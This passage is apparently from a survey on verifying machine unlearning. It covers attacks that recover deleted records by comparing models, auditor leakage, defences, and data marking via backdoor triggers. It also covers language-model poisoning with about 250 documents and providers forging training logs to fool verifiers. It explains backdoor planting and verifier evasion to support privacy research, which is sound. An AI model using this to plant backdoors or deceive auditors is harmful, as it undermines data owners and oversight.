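The contrast with neural networks probably comes from randomness in training. This kind of regression has one best solution, so retraining adds no random variation and the whole difference between the two models comes from the deleted record. Bertran and colleagues extended their attack to other simple image classifiers, where the reconstructions were less exact but still resembled the deleted photographs.

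#### Deleted text

In the experiment closest to Ana's case, Wu, Pang and colleagues (*Breaking the Gold Standard*, 2025) fine-tuned language models on a collection of texts, then fine-tuned the same base models again without a tenth of the collection. Their attacker knows the first half of each deleted passage and has either the parameters of both models or saved token probabilities. Someone who knew Ana's name, her date of birth and the hospital's standard form might be able to write the opening of her summary, though probably not half of it.

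The attacker compares the two models and favours words that became less likely after the deletion. The table shows how often this method reproduced the second half of a deleted passage exactly.

| Texts and model | Updated model only | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU, Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
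| TOFU, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |

The updated model alone revealed almost nothing, so retraining protected the deleted text from anyone who had only that model. Most of Llama's leakage on MUSE came from the original, which reproduced 38.4% of the passages unaided. Access to the updated model as well added 5.4 percentage points, because comparing the two showed which of the original's predictions came from the deleted text. Keeping the original private would therefore have prevented nearly all of the leakage in these experiments. The updated model helped less when Wu and colleagues had trained the original for longer, because the original had then memorised more of the text.

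In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider attacks that use both models unrealistic because providers normally overwrite the old one. The objection is good if the attacker arrives after the replacement, but a customer may have saved the old model's answers. Overwriting is also not enough when the provider removes a whole class. Zheng and colleagues show that someone with only the updated model can often work out which class is missing. For example, if a hospital withdrew all its records of one disease from a diagnostic classifier, a customer could possibly tell which disease it was.

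### People whose records stay

People who didn't request deletion can lose privacy too. Chen and colleagues found only a small effect, with a ROC-AUC below 0.6 for identifying retained records after the provider deleted one other record. Later studies found much larger effects, but they deleted more data and used models that had memorised more of their training data.

*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who is also the person requesting the deletion. The attacker asks the provider to remove 5% of the training images, queries the models from before and after the deletion as if to check it, and uses the answers to find out which other images are still in the training set. This works because a model's predictions for images it has memorised hardly change when other images are removed, while its predictions for unfamiliar images change more. For example,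 the probability of the correct label might stay at 0.99 for a retained photograph but fall from 0.80 to 0.65 for one the model never saw.

With equal numbers of retained and unseen images, the attack was right 91% to 94% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 82% on SVHN, a set of house-number photos. The same kind of attack using only one model's confidence was already right 82% to 86% of the time on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on SVHN. Comparing the two models raised accuracy by roughly 8 to 13 percentage points.

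Some of the CIFAR-10 result may have a cause other than the deletion. One network's accuracy on unseen images fell from 81.3% to 67.1% after retraining, a surprisingly large loss for removing one image in twenty. If something else about the training had changed, that would have shifted the predictions for unseen images and helped the attacker. This can't explain the SVHN result, because accuracy there fell by less than one percentage point. However, all of these models had memorised their retained images perfectly, and a model that had memorised less would probably leak less.

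The attack still worked when the requester removed only 2.5% of the data. Ana has just one summary among thousands, so her influence on the model is much smaller. A hospital that withdrew all of its records would be a more plausible attacker.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that sorts records into three groups: deleted, retained and never used. The attacker sees the probabilities both models output, but doesn't know the models' architecture or the unlearning method. The paper measures success with an F1 score, which penalises both missed records and false alarms. For one image network, the overall score ranged from 57% to 96% across three datasets and five unlearning methods. Random guessing among three equal groups would score about 33%.

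Fu and colleagues also report that unlearning makes retained records easier to identify even without the original model. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary membership attack identified about 80% of the retained images when run on the original model and more than 90% when run on a retrained one. Using both models raised the figure to 96%. They suggest that a model fits the remaining records more closely when it is trained without the forget set. They compare this with the *privacy onion effect*, an earlier finding that removing the most exposed records makes others more exposed.

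The percentages for retained images overstate how well the attacks work because they don't count false alarms, so an attack could score higher just by labelling more images "retained". On CIFAR-100, the attack using both models recognised 95.7% of the retained images after retraining, but its F1 score for that group, which does count false alarms, was 80.8%.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Pythia with 70 million parameters, to classify texts. After retraining, the overall F1 score was 73.7% on short sentences and 64.1% on news documents. The sentence classifier labelled 99% of its training sentences correctly but only 46% of new ones, so it had largely memorised the training set. None of these studies tested membership of retained records in a model that writes text, as one drafting discharge summaries would.

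### A curious auditor

Letting only a trusted auditor run the tests still compromises privacy, as Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) show in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*. In their setup, the auditor follows the agreed procedure but also wants to know whose records are still in the training data, and the provider may do only part of the deletion. The auditor knows the forget set, can train other models on similar data, and can query the updated model and receive probabilities, but never sees the original model.

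They describe a partial deletion with a number η (eta), between 0 and 1:

updated parameters = original parameters + η × (full unlearning update)

If full unlearning would change a parameter from 0.50 to 0.40, a provider with η = 0.7 changes it to 0.43. An honest provider has η = 1, and one that does nothing has η = 0.

Two games then measure what the auditor can learn from the model's answers:

- In the *compliance game*, the provider supplies a model with either a full or a partial deletion, and the auditor decides which it is. The error rate α is the chance that the auditor accepts a partial deletion, and α′ is the chance that the auditor rejects a full one.
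- In the *curiosity game*, the auditor uses the same answers to guess whether a particular person's record is in the retain set. The auditor's advantage over random guessing is β, which is 0 if the answers are no help and 1 if they settle the matter.

The main theorem connects the two games:

β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′) − a remainder

The expression 1 − α − α′ measures how good the audit is. It is 0 for an auditor who flips a coin and 1 for one who never makes a mistake. Unless κ (kappa) is 0, a better audit raises the minimum amount the auditor can learn about the retained person.

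This is because both games depend on detecting small changes in the parameters. An unfinished deletion shifts the parameters in one direction, and including a particular person's record shifts them in another. If the two directions overlap, a query sensitive to one shift is also sensitive to the other. The overlap might be large for a patient from Ana's ward whose summary uses the same template, and close to zero for a patient whose record has nothing in common with hers.

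κ measures how strongly the games are linked for a given person. It has three parts:

κ = overlap × (influence of this person's record ÷ combined influence of the forget set) ÷ (1 − η)

Suppose the overlap is 0.5 and the person's record has 0.4 times the influence of the whole forget set. If the provider has deleted nothing, κ is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If it has done half of the deletion, κ doubles to 0.4. It rises because a smaller shortfall is harder to detect, so an auditor who can detect it must have answers precise enough to reveal more about individual records too. The rise doesn't mean that a more honest provider exposes people more.

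In simulations with forget sets of up to 10% of the data, Tang and colleagues put the factor at 0.2 or more for the most exposed retained record. If the auditor wrongly accepts 5% of partial deletions and wrongly rejects 5% of full ones, then

β ≥ 0.2 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.05) = 0.18

before subtracting the remainder. Starting from even odds, an auditor with that advantage would guess correctly 59% of the time. That is a long way from identifying someone with confidence, and it applies to the worst case. Most retained records overlapped very little with the forget set and were much safer.

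#### How far the theorem reaches

The proof covers only models with a convex loss, such as the logistic regression in the simulations, which used synthetic data with two features and four classes. It also assumes generic queries, which the auditor chooses without reference to the person in question. An auditor could choose queries that reveal nothing about the people in the retain set, but only by knowing who they are. The provider has that information, but an auditor who suspects the provider can't safely let it choose the queries.

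The remainder shrinks as the training set grows, if the number of queries and the noise in the answers stay fixed. But each record's effect on the answers also shrinks, so a large training set doesn't necessarily make the remainder negligible compared with that effect. The 0.18 figure is therefore better treated as an illustration of the trade-off than as a guaranteed minimum for a real audit. In the simulations, the most exposed record leaked more than the theoretical minimum.

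For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Tang and colleagues trained 128 networks on shopping records and 32 on CIFAR-10, then used approximate methods to remove 1,000 and 500 records, respectively. As the auditor made more queries, up to 30, audit errors fell but retained records became easier to identify. Ten random queries were enough to detect a provider that had done only a tenth of the deletion. Leakage was greater when the whole forget set came from one class, because retained records in that class resembled the deleted ones. These results show the same tension in the cases tested, but they don't prove that every audit of a neural network must leak.

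This auditor queries only the updated model, so withholding or destroying the original doesn't remove the tension. It does protect against attacks that need both models, including reconstructing deleted text. An auditor with both models has all of this auditor's information and more.

### Ways to limit the leakage

#### Adding noise

Differential privacy adds noise during training so that no single record can change the model much. Bertran and colleagues recommend it for models subject to deletion requests. In Chen and colleagues' tests on logistic regression, it reduced the attack's ROC-AUC from about 0.97 to between 0.48 and 0.52.

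This defense can make models much less accurate. Xue and colleagues reduced their attack's accuracy to roughly 50%, the level of guessing, but report drops of 33% to 43% in the models' accuracy. *Game-Theoretic Machine Unlearning* (2024) also notes that differential privacy reduces membership leakage but worsens performance. A provider can instead add noise after the deletion, before releasing the updated model. When Hu and colleagues added enough noise to blur the reconstructed photographs, the model kept about 93% of its previous accuracy.

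Noise also makes verification harder, because noise that hides Ana's record from a stranger hides it from her too. Tang and colleagues find that noise in the answers reduces what the auditor can learn about others but makes the audit less reliable, so it doesn't improve the trade-off between privacy and verification. An auditor can also cancel out the noise by asking more questions. A provider that used differential privacy from the start could at least tell Ana that no single record had much influence on the model, which may be worth more to her than an inconclusive test.

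#### Giving less detailed answers

Returning only the highest probability barely weakens the attack. In Chen and colleagues' logistic regression tests, the attack's ROC-AUC fell only from about 0.97 to 0.95. Returning only the label brought it close to 0.5, because deleting one record rarely changes the predicted label. But they warn that an attacker may be able to estimate the missing probabilities by collecting labels for many slightly different inputs.

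Fu and colleagues found that labels gave less protection against their three-group attack. The table gives their results for a small image network on CIFAR-10 after retraining. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which makes memorisation harder. Differential privacy is set to ε = 5.

| Defence | Overall attack F1 | Attack F1 for retained records | Model's test accuracy |
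|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| Labels only | 53.3% | 61.0% | 68.0% |
| Dropout | 43.9% | 42.2% | 63.2% |
| Differential privacy | 34.6% | 12.3% | 49.8% |

Predicted labels still leak information here because the network gets all its training images right but almost a third of new ones wrong, so a correct answer is some evidence that an image was in the training data. Dropout looks like the best compromise in this experiment, since it removed much of the leakage while lowering accuracy by about five percentage points.

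Withholding probabilities would also stop outsiders from calculating the log-probability gap, although an auditor could still receive the probabilities privately. GapVeil also hides deletions from users, but it keeps the original model in service.

#### Processing requests in batches

In the clinic example, removing two records together hid Ben's figures in a combined total. The evidence that this also works for models is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that their attack's ROC-AUC fell from 0.972 when the provider deleted one of 5,000 records to 0.842 when it deleted ten together. But they also report 0.940 when the provider deleted ten records and added ten new ones. This is hard to reconcile with 0.842, since the additions should have made the deletions harder to spot.

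Deleting records in batches seems to help most against attacks that reconstruct data from the model's parameters, where the attacker has to separate the contributions of many records. In the language model experiments by Wu and colleagues, however, the size of the forget set made little difference, because the attacker could use the opening of a passage to identify which record to look for. Fu and colleagues found that their attack worked better with larger forget sets, probably because larger sets changed the model's predictions more.

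Tang and colleagues' results suggest that larger batches protect better against a curious auditor. In their simulations, κ was inversely proportional to the square root of the forget set's size, so quadrupling the batch size halved it. However, κ fell more slowly for the most exposed people. Larger batches would also make Ana wait longer and make her deletion harder to check.

#### Keeping audits separate from public access

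The provider could give the auditor detailed access to both models and give the public access only to the current one. This would stop customers from copying both sets of parameters or querying the models side by side. Customers could still save answers before an update and compare them with later ones, so the provider would still need to limit the detail in the public model's answers.

The auditor's access needs limits as well. Tang and colleagues argue that broad restrictions, such as allowing only queries about the forget set, leave the worst-case leakage in place. Queries tailored to avoid that leakage would themselves reveal who is in the retain set. Tang and colleagues recommend combining differential privacy in training, unlearning methods that preserve its protection, and cryptographic proof that the provider ran the procedure. They regard a complete design as an open problem.

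The auditor could avoid much of the risk to the public by testing Ana's summary against suitable controls, keeping the controls' scores confidential and telling her only the result. Even the log-probabilities for her own summary would tell her little about anyone else, since she already has the text. She would learn far more about other people if she could submit any text she liked.

That makes it important to check who is asking. If Ana could submit a neighbour's discharge summary as her own, a reply that the provider had deleted it, or had never used it, would tell her whether the neighbour's record had been in the training data. The provider would have to confirm that the summary was hers before accepting the request, and the auditor would have to do so before giving any answer.

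## Can users check deletion with marked samples instead of the original model?

A comparison test relies on the trace a record left in the model, which may be too faint to measure. Users who can alter their records before submitting them can instead add a recognisable mark that trains the model to give an unusual response, then later test whether it still does. This test requires only ordinary queries, not a copy of the original model or anyone else's records.

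The technique comes from *backdoor attacks*, in which someone adds a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels, to some training images and gives those images a false label. The model learns to give that label whenever an image contains the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. In 2020, Sommer and colleagues proposed that users could mark their own data this way to catch a provider that ignored a deletion request. The published version, *Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022), tests the idea on more data and against more defences.

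### Athena step by step

Suppose a photographer named Carla uploads several hundred pictures to a company that trains an image classifier with ten labels. Under Athena, she would do the following:

1. Before uploading, she secretly picks four random pixel positions and a target label, for example "bird". In some of her pictures, she sets those four pixels to white and changes the label to "bird". For text, the user replaces four of the last 15 words instead.
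2. Once the company has trained the model, she adds her trigger to other pictures and counts how often the model answers "bird". This tells her whether the mark has worked. She also tries a trigger that she has never used, to estimate how the model would respond if it had not seen hers.
3. She asks the company to delete all her data.
4. When the company reports that it has finished, she submits a new batch of pictures with her trigger and counts the "bird" answers again.
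5. She decides between two hypotheses: the company deleted her data, or it kept her data.

Carla needs only the predicted label, so the test works with an API that doesn't return probabilities. She has to query the model before her deletion request, because a low count afterwards is weak evidence of deletion if the model never learned the mark.

Sommer and colleagues suggest that the user connect through an anonymity network such as Tor to stop the company from recognising her queries and sending them to a different model.

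### Choosing between "deleted" and "kept"

The model won't respond to the trigger every time, and a model that never saw it will sometimes answer "bird" anyway. Carla can therefore accuse an honest company or miss a dishonest one.

Suppose she sends ten marked pictures. The model answers "bird" 90% of the time if the company kept her data and 10% of the time if it deleted the data. If each answer has the same chance r of being "bird", independently of the others, then the chance of exactly k such answers in n queries is

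C(n, k) × rᵏ × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k queries out of n. Carla decides on "kept" if she gets five or more. For an honest company, the chance of exactly five is 252 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.15%. Adding the chances of six to ten brings the total to 0.16%. She misses a dishonest company only if she gets four or fewer, which has a chance of about 0.015%. Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other:

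| "Bird" answers needed for a verdict of "kept" | Honest company wrongly accused | Dishonest company missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3% | 0.0009% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 0.015% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 0.16% |

Sommer and colleagues limit false accusations to 0.1%, so under their rule Carla would need six.

The result depends heavily on how well the model has learned the mark. If the model responded to the mark only 50% of the time when the company had kept her data, she would miss a dishonest company 38% of the time with a threshold of five. If she increased the number of queries to 30 and the threshold to ten, she would miss a dishonest company about 2% of the time and falsely accuse an honest one about 0.05% of the time.

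### Results on six datasets

In the main experiments, 5% of users marked half of their data, each with their own trigger. The table gives the results for five of the six datasets. "Response" is the share of marked inputs that received the target label.

| Data | Response if kept | Response if deleted | Model accuracy without marks | Model accuracy with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST handwriting | 95.6% | 11.0% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
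| CIFAR-10 photographs | 95.7% | 7.8% | 91.0% | 90.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 93.9% | 0.1% | 76.1% | 75.5% |
| AG News articles | 95.6% | 26.5% | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| 20News forum posts | 75.4% | 4.5% | 81.2% | 81.3% |

AG News has only four labels, so a model that has never seen the trigger gives the target label about a quarter of the time. With 30 queries and the false accusation rate limited to 0.1%, the calculated chance of missing a dishonest provider was below one in a billion on every dataset. A membership inference test with the same number of queries and the same limit would have missed a dishonest provider 95% of the time on CIFAR-10.

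Those tiny figures come from average response rates, and individual users did worse. A single user failed to catch a dishonest provider 3.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.1% of the time on AG News. Some users also got high response rates from a model that had never trained on their data, probably because another user had picked a similar trigger and the same label. Extra queries wouldn't help these users, because the other user's mark would affect all of them.

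Users can reduce this problem by planting several triggers with different labels and relying on the one with the lowest response. They can also pool their results. On CIFAR-10, two users who did this missed a dishonest provider 0.1% of the time, and three missed one less than 0.001% of the time.

### Conditions that many requesters can't meet

Carla had to mark her data before the company trained its model. Ana never had that chance, because a hospital wrote her discharge summary and somebody else passed it to the company. Volunteers could mark their own data and test the company on everyone's behalf. This would probably expose the company if it ignored all deletion requests, but it wouldn't show Ana whether the company had missed hers.

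Users also need enough samples to mark. Sommer and colleagues say a user needs at least a few tens. The average CIFAR-10 user in their experiments held 120 photographs and marked about 60. They also tested EMNIST with only one user marking images. With 50 marked images, the response rate was 48.3% and the user would fail to detect a dishonest provider 3% of the time. With 100, the response rate rose to 77.5% and the chance of failure became negligible. They suggest that people with too few samples could create more. That is easy with photographs on a social network, but a patient can't add invented discharge summaries to a hospital's files.

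The mark can also disappear while the genuine data remains. Marked records carry a false label, and an approximate unlearning method may quickly erase the link between mark and label with little effect on what the model learned from the user's other records. In their work on TAPE, Wang and colleagues found that when accuracy on marked samples had fallen to zero, accuracy on the genuine deleted data was still around 80%. But accuracy on ordinary test data was also around 80%, so the genuine data might have been forgotten too, and users can't tell from the missing mark whether it was. This objection is much weaker if the provider retrains without any of the user's data, since that removes the marked and genuine records together.

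Marks did little damage to overall accuracy in Athena's experiments, but marking samples deliberately teaches the model a mistake. That mistake is harmful in some applications, such as when a trigger makes a model label any medical scan as healthy. Sommer and colleagues reply that only the user knows the trigger, and that malicious users could plant backdoors anyway. They also suggest using a special label that the provider never gives in real predictions. This would make the marks safe but would also show the provider which records had them.

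A provider may have good reasons to remove marked samples when it cleans its training data. Sommer and colleagues tried three defences, and the most effective, SPECTRE, usually found 40% to 60% of the marked samples. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the response rate to 59.4%, which was still enough for a reliable test with 30 queries. In a separate simulation, removing half of the marked samples left a response rate of 80.6%. Removing 70% left only 25.2%, and the test then missed a dishonest provider about 80% of the time. Users can find out whether the response is too weak by checking it before they request deletion.

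Later training can weaken a mark too. When the researchers trained a CIFAR-10 model further on 3,840 new images, the response rate fell only slightly. They recommend testing soon after the deletion request, and suggest that users submit marked data again if the provider keeps updating the model.

### Marks in language models

Athena's text experiments used small classifiers that sort articles by topic. A model that writes text has no fixed set of labels and usually has far more training data, so one person's mark might get lost.

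The size of the collection may matter less than it appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that disrupts a model's output, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. A publisher or prolific blogger might have 250 documents in a training set, but most people asking for deletion would not.

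In *SLIM*, Wu and Cao (2026) designed a mark for someone with only a few texts. The user splits one text into an opening and a continuation, then uses a language model to write many versions, each with a reworded opening that keeps the same meaning and a completely different continuation. A model trained on these versions becomes unusually uncertain about what follows that opening. To detect this, the user requests 60 continuations of the opening and another 60 after cutting its last three words, then compares how much the first few words of the continuations vary in each set.

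In a collection of 500,000 research abstracts, 16 versions of one text were enough for Wu and Cao to detect the mark in Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model, when they could also run the test on its base model. Without the base model, they used 64 versions. They didn't detect the mark in a 1-billion-parameter model. Further fine-tuning weakened the mark, sometimes almost to the detection threshold, but it remained detectable in all three texts they tested.

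SLIM shows whether a provider used a text, but Wu and Cao didn't test whether the mark disappears after unlearning. SLIM would also be a poor choice for medical records, because 16 versions of Ana's summary, each with a different continuation, could give the model up to 16 false accounts of what happened to her.

*WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests deletion with marks that don't rely on false statements. Each data owner uses a secret key to rephrase their texts, which keeps the meaning but leaves a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A model fine-tuned on those texts picks up some of the pattern. After the deletion, the owner prompts the model with parts of the texts and uses the key to look for the pattern in its answers. The test needs only these answers, not log-probabilities or a retrained reference model.

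The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on abstracts from 20 subject areas, treating each area as a separate owner with 400 abstracts. They then retrained it without one owner's data and measured how well the watermark separated that owner's texts from the retained ones. The table compares the watermark's ROC-AUC with that of ROUGE, which measures how closely a model's answer matches the original wording.

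| Similar texts left in the retain set | ROUGE | WaterDrum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.974 | 0.965 |
| Paraphrases of the deleted texts | 0.960 | 0.963 |
| Exact copies of the deleted texts | 0.334 | 0.957 |

Word matching failed when exact copies of the deleted text remained, because the model could still reproduce the wording. WaterDrum still worked because the copies belonged to another owner and carried a different key. In Ana's case, it could distinguish her summary from a referral letter that repeats it, if the two had been marked with different keys. The test is therefore better for checking whether a record was deleted than whether its content was erased.

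The score also tracked partial deletion. When Lu and colleagues retrained the model with different shares of the forget set left in, the average score rose almost in proportion to that share. A score near zero is meaningful on its own. But they set the original model's score to 1, so an owner estimating how much data remained would need a measurement from before the deletion.

These results apply to owners with hundreds of texts and don't establish that one summary would leave a detectable pattern. The hospital would also have to rephrase its summaries before sending them, which doctors might reasonably resist.

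### Three attempts to loosen the conditions

Other researchers have tried to avoid Athena's false labels, its separation of marked from genuine records, or the need to act before training. *Really Unlearned?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) deletes one set of images and tests a different one. *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the mark inside genuine images without changing their labels. *EVE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) waits until the deletion request to alter the data. *SMS* and *EVE* are by the same group as *TAPE*.

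| Method | When the user alters the data | Outputs needed from before the deletion? | Tried on large language models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athena | Before training | Yes, to confirm that the model learned the mark | No, only images and small text classifiers |
| WaterDrum | Before training | Only to estimate how much data remains | Yes |
| Influential sample pairs | Before training | Yes | No, only images |
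| SMS | Before training | Yes, to confirm that the model learned the mark | No, only images |
| EVE | With the deletion request | Yes | No, only images |

#### Influential sample pairs

In Athena, the records that the user asks to delete contain the trigger that the user later tests. Xu and colleagues worry that a dishonest provider could use this trigger to work out which answers to change, so they use two kinds of image. The user very slightly alters some images, called *trigger samples*, and keeps their correct labels, so that a model trained on them misclassifies a separate image, called the *reaction sample*. The user then asks the provider to delete the trigger samples. If the provider complies, the model should start classifying the reaction sample correctly.

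The user finds the right alterations by comparing two gradients. One shows how the parameters would have to change for the model to give the reaction sample the wrong label, and the other shows how training on the altered trigger samples would change them. The user adjusts the trigger samples until the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, so that ordinary training on correctly labelled images also produces the chosen mistake.

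In tests on five image datasets, the model misclassified every reaction sample before deletion and classified it correctly after retraining. Altering the trigger samples had almost no effect on the model's overall accuracy. But Xu and colleagues altered 5% of the training set to get these results, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. The user also has to know the model's architecture. To avoid altering samples, Xu and colleagues tried finding pairs that already existed in the data. This worked on simple handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10.

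The result is also less specific than Athena's. A model normally classifies samples correctly, so a routine update that weakened the planted mistake could look like a deletion. Xu and colleagues leave a statistical test for later work.

#### Seeds inside genuine images

In SMS, the user adds a *seed* to each genuine image, such as a faint "7" in one corner. Since the labels stay the same, the provider has to make the model learn the seed in some other way, so it trains the model to both classify and reconstruct each image. The user then submits a seeded image and uses their own small network to check whether the seed appears in the reconstruction.

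When 0.6% of the CIFAR-10 images contained seeds, the check found the seed 97.7% of the time before deletion and never after retraining. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the detection rate fell from 95.4% to 2.1%. The seed also disappeared after approximate unlearning. Faint seeds were harder for the model to learn, and at one-fifth strength, the check found them only 65.7% of the time.

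Wang and colleagues argue that the seed is a better sign of deletion than a backdoor because the model learns it as part of the genuine image. Their mathematical argument supports only the narrower claim that, to reconstruct an image, a model must store far more about it than its label. A model could still lose the seed and keep other details of the image.

The provider has to agree to this in advance, train the extra task and let users see the reconstructions. Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 10% to 20% relative to a backdoor method, but their running times were about 40% longer than for training without verification. It is also odd to check whether a model has forgotten a picture by first training it to reproduce that picture.

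#### Altering the data at the time of the request

EVE is the only one of the three that would help a user who did nothing before training. The user first finds target images that the model was not trained on but classifies correctly. They then make small changes to the images awaiting deletion, again by matching gradients, so that unlearning the changed versions will also make the model misclassify the targets. They submit these versions with the deletion request and, once the provider has finished, check whether the model misclassifies the targets.

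To pass Wang and colleagues' test, the model must misclassify the targets significantly more often than random guessing would. With ten labels, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so with 30 targets and 95% confidence, their formula requires at least 29 wrong answers. In their main comparison, the model got every target wrong after unlearning on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the process took 3.9 seconds, compared with 613 seconds for a backdoor method, which included the original training, and the model's accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 79.4%. Training the model further on the altered images didn't produce the signal, which suggests that it is specific to unlearning.

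EVE still requires the user to calculate gradients on the original model or build an imitation of it by querying it many times. The user and the provider also have to agree on an approximate unlearning algorithm. If the provider instead dropped the requested images and retrained, it would never use the altered versions. Retraining would therefore not push the model towards misclassifying the targets, and the provider would wrongly fail the check.

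A pass is good evidence that the provider ran the agreed algorithm on the images the user sent, but it doesn't measure how much the model still reflects the original images.

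## What if the provider cannot be trusted?

Every test so far depends on something the provider supplies, such as a label, a log-probability or a copy of the model. An honest provider's mistake will show up in that evidence, but a dishonest provider can choose what the tester sees. Zhou and colleagues, who developed RUV, showed in November 2026 that verifiers relying on a model's outputs can accept a model whose internals have not changed. Checking a provider's records of its retraining may not be enough either. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a provider could pass such a check while its model kept information from the deleted data.

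### Why the parameters can't prove that data was unused

As mentioned earlier, Thudi and colleagues argue that different datasets can produce the same model. Their argument starts from how training works. The software usually takes a group of records, called a *minibatch*, calculates a gradient for each one, and applies the average:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient of the minibatch

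Only the average of a minibatch's gradients affects the model. Suppose a minibatch contains Ana's summary and two others, and their gradients for one parameter are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.3. Three other patients' summaries with gradients of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 have the same average, so they would change the parameter by the same amount. In a real model, the averages would have to match for millions of parameters at once, which is much harder to achieve.

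If a suitable substitute existed for every minibatch that contained Ana's summary, training without the summary could also have produced the original model. A test that measured the distance between the updated model and a model trained without her summary could then pass a provider that had changed nothing.

A training log is not conclusive proof of unlearning. In *proof of learning*, the trainer saves the parameters at regular checkpoints, along with the minibatches and settings that led from each checkpoint to the next. A verifier repeats some of the steps and compares the results. Xue and colleagues describe how researchers adapted this scheme for unlearning by requiring that an auditor be able to reproduce the steps and that no minibatch contain a deleted record. The verifier must also tolerate small discrepancies, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different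 hardware.

Proof of learning defended against thieves who have only the finished model and would have to invent the whole log. A provider already has a genuine log, so it would need to alter only the entries that involve Ana's summary. Thudi and colleagues compare the log to an album of photographs taken while a Lego castle was being built. A thief would have to fake the whole album, but the builder could retouch just the few photographs that show a particular brick.

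Larger minibatches make these coincidences more likely. If the gradients of individual records have variance σ², the average over b records has variance σ²/b, and

Pr[average is at least ε from the mean] ≤ σ²/(b × ε²)

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, this probability is at most 10% for a minibatch of 1,000 records and 1% for one of 10,000. If the averages of two minibatches are both within 0.1 of the mean, they are within 0.2 of each other, even if the minibatches share no records. Thudi and colleagues prove that for any error tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that a completely separate dataset could imitate. The proof assumes an unlimited supply of new data and a free choice of minibatch size, so it shows that such coincidences exist, but not that a company with a few thousand discharge summaries could find one.

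Thudi and colleagues also tried it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With minibatches of 1,000, they matched individual training steps to within about 10⁻⁶, measured as the distance between the two sets of parameters. They describe these as initial results and expect an arms race between better imitations and better checks. They conclude that a provider has to show both that its procedure would remove a record's effect and that it carried out that procedure.

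### How realistic the coincidences are

Whether an error of 10⁻⁶ would escape notice depends on how much honest reruns differ. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this for four models with up to 5.7 million parameters. At standard 32-bit precision, honest reruns on the same graphics card differed by at most about 10⁻⁶, and by only about 10⁻⁸ for the digit model.

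The known ways of finding substitutes usually produced errors far larger than honest ones. Replacing a whole minibatch gave an error at least 10,000 times the largest honest error at standard precision. Replacing a single record in a large minibatch was easier, but the error still ranged from about ten times the honest error to almost 100,000 times. The gap was narrowest with bfloat16, a less precise number format, where some substitutes for single records had errors no larger than honest ones.

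Training normally uses Ana's summary once in every pass through the data, so a provider would have to replace it successfully each time. Suliman and colleagues found that records were easiest to replace when the model already predicted them well, since such records barely affect the average. A memorised record may therefore be easy to replace late in training, but the provider would also have to replace it earlier, while the model was still learning it.

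*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other set of records could have produced a given training step. The conditions are easy to check, and they held at every checkpoint sampled in the paper's experiments. This result and that of Thudi and colleagues seem to conflict because they assume different verifiers. As Suliman and colleagues explain, the unforgeability work requires an exact match, while Thudi and colleagues allow a small error.

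An exact match is possible only if the verifier has the original hardware and software. On a different graphics card, Suliman and colleagues found errors of up to 10⁻⁶ for the digit model even with an honest provider, about the same as the error in Thudi and colleagues' imitations. A verifier that set its limit at 10⁻⁸ after testing only its own card could reject an honest provider, while a limit of 10⁻⁶ might let some imitations through.

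Suliman and colleagues also looked for different sets of images that produce exactly the same training step. If pixels could have any value, there might be infinitely many such sets. But real pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the team conjectures, without proof, that finding a valid set is computationally infeasible even for logistic regression. Thudi and colleagues are therefore right that a log can't, in principle, prove that data wasn't used, but a well-equipped verifier would have a considerable chance of catching a provider that simply altered an old log.

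### What statistical tests can still show

A close match with a retrained reference is good evidence that Ana's summary no longer influences the model, though it doesn't prove how the provider produced the model.

However, a good result is weaker evidence if the provider is dishonest. The error rates in most of the experiments described earlier come from providers that weren't trying to pass. If a test wrongly accepts 5% of incomplete deletions by chance, two independent tests would both accept the same one only 0.25% of the time. That calculation doesn't hold if the provider has prepared for the tests, because its passes aren't random errors.

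Evidence that a deletion failed is more reliable than evidence that it succeeded, since a provider has little reason to fake a failure. If the updated model completes Ana's summary word for word, either the company didn't remove the summary's influence or the model learned the same text from another copy. Suliman and colleagues point out that a provider could respond with an altered log in which the record never appears. Given their measurements, an auditor who could rerun the log would have a good chance of exposing the alteration.

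### A cryptographic proof of unlearning

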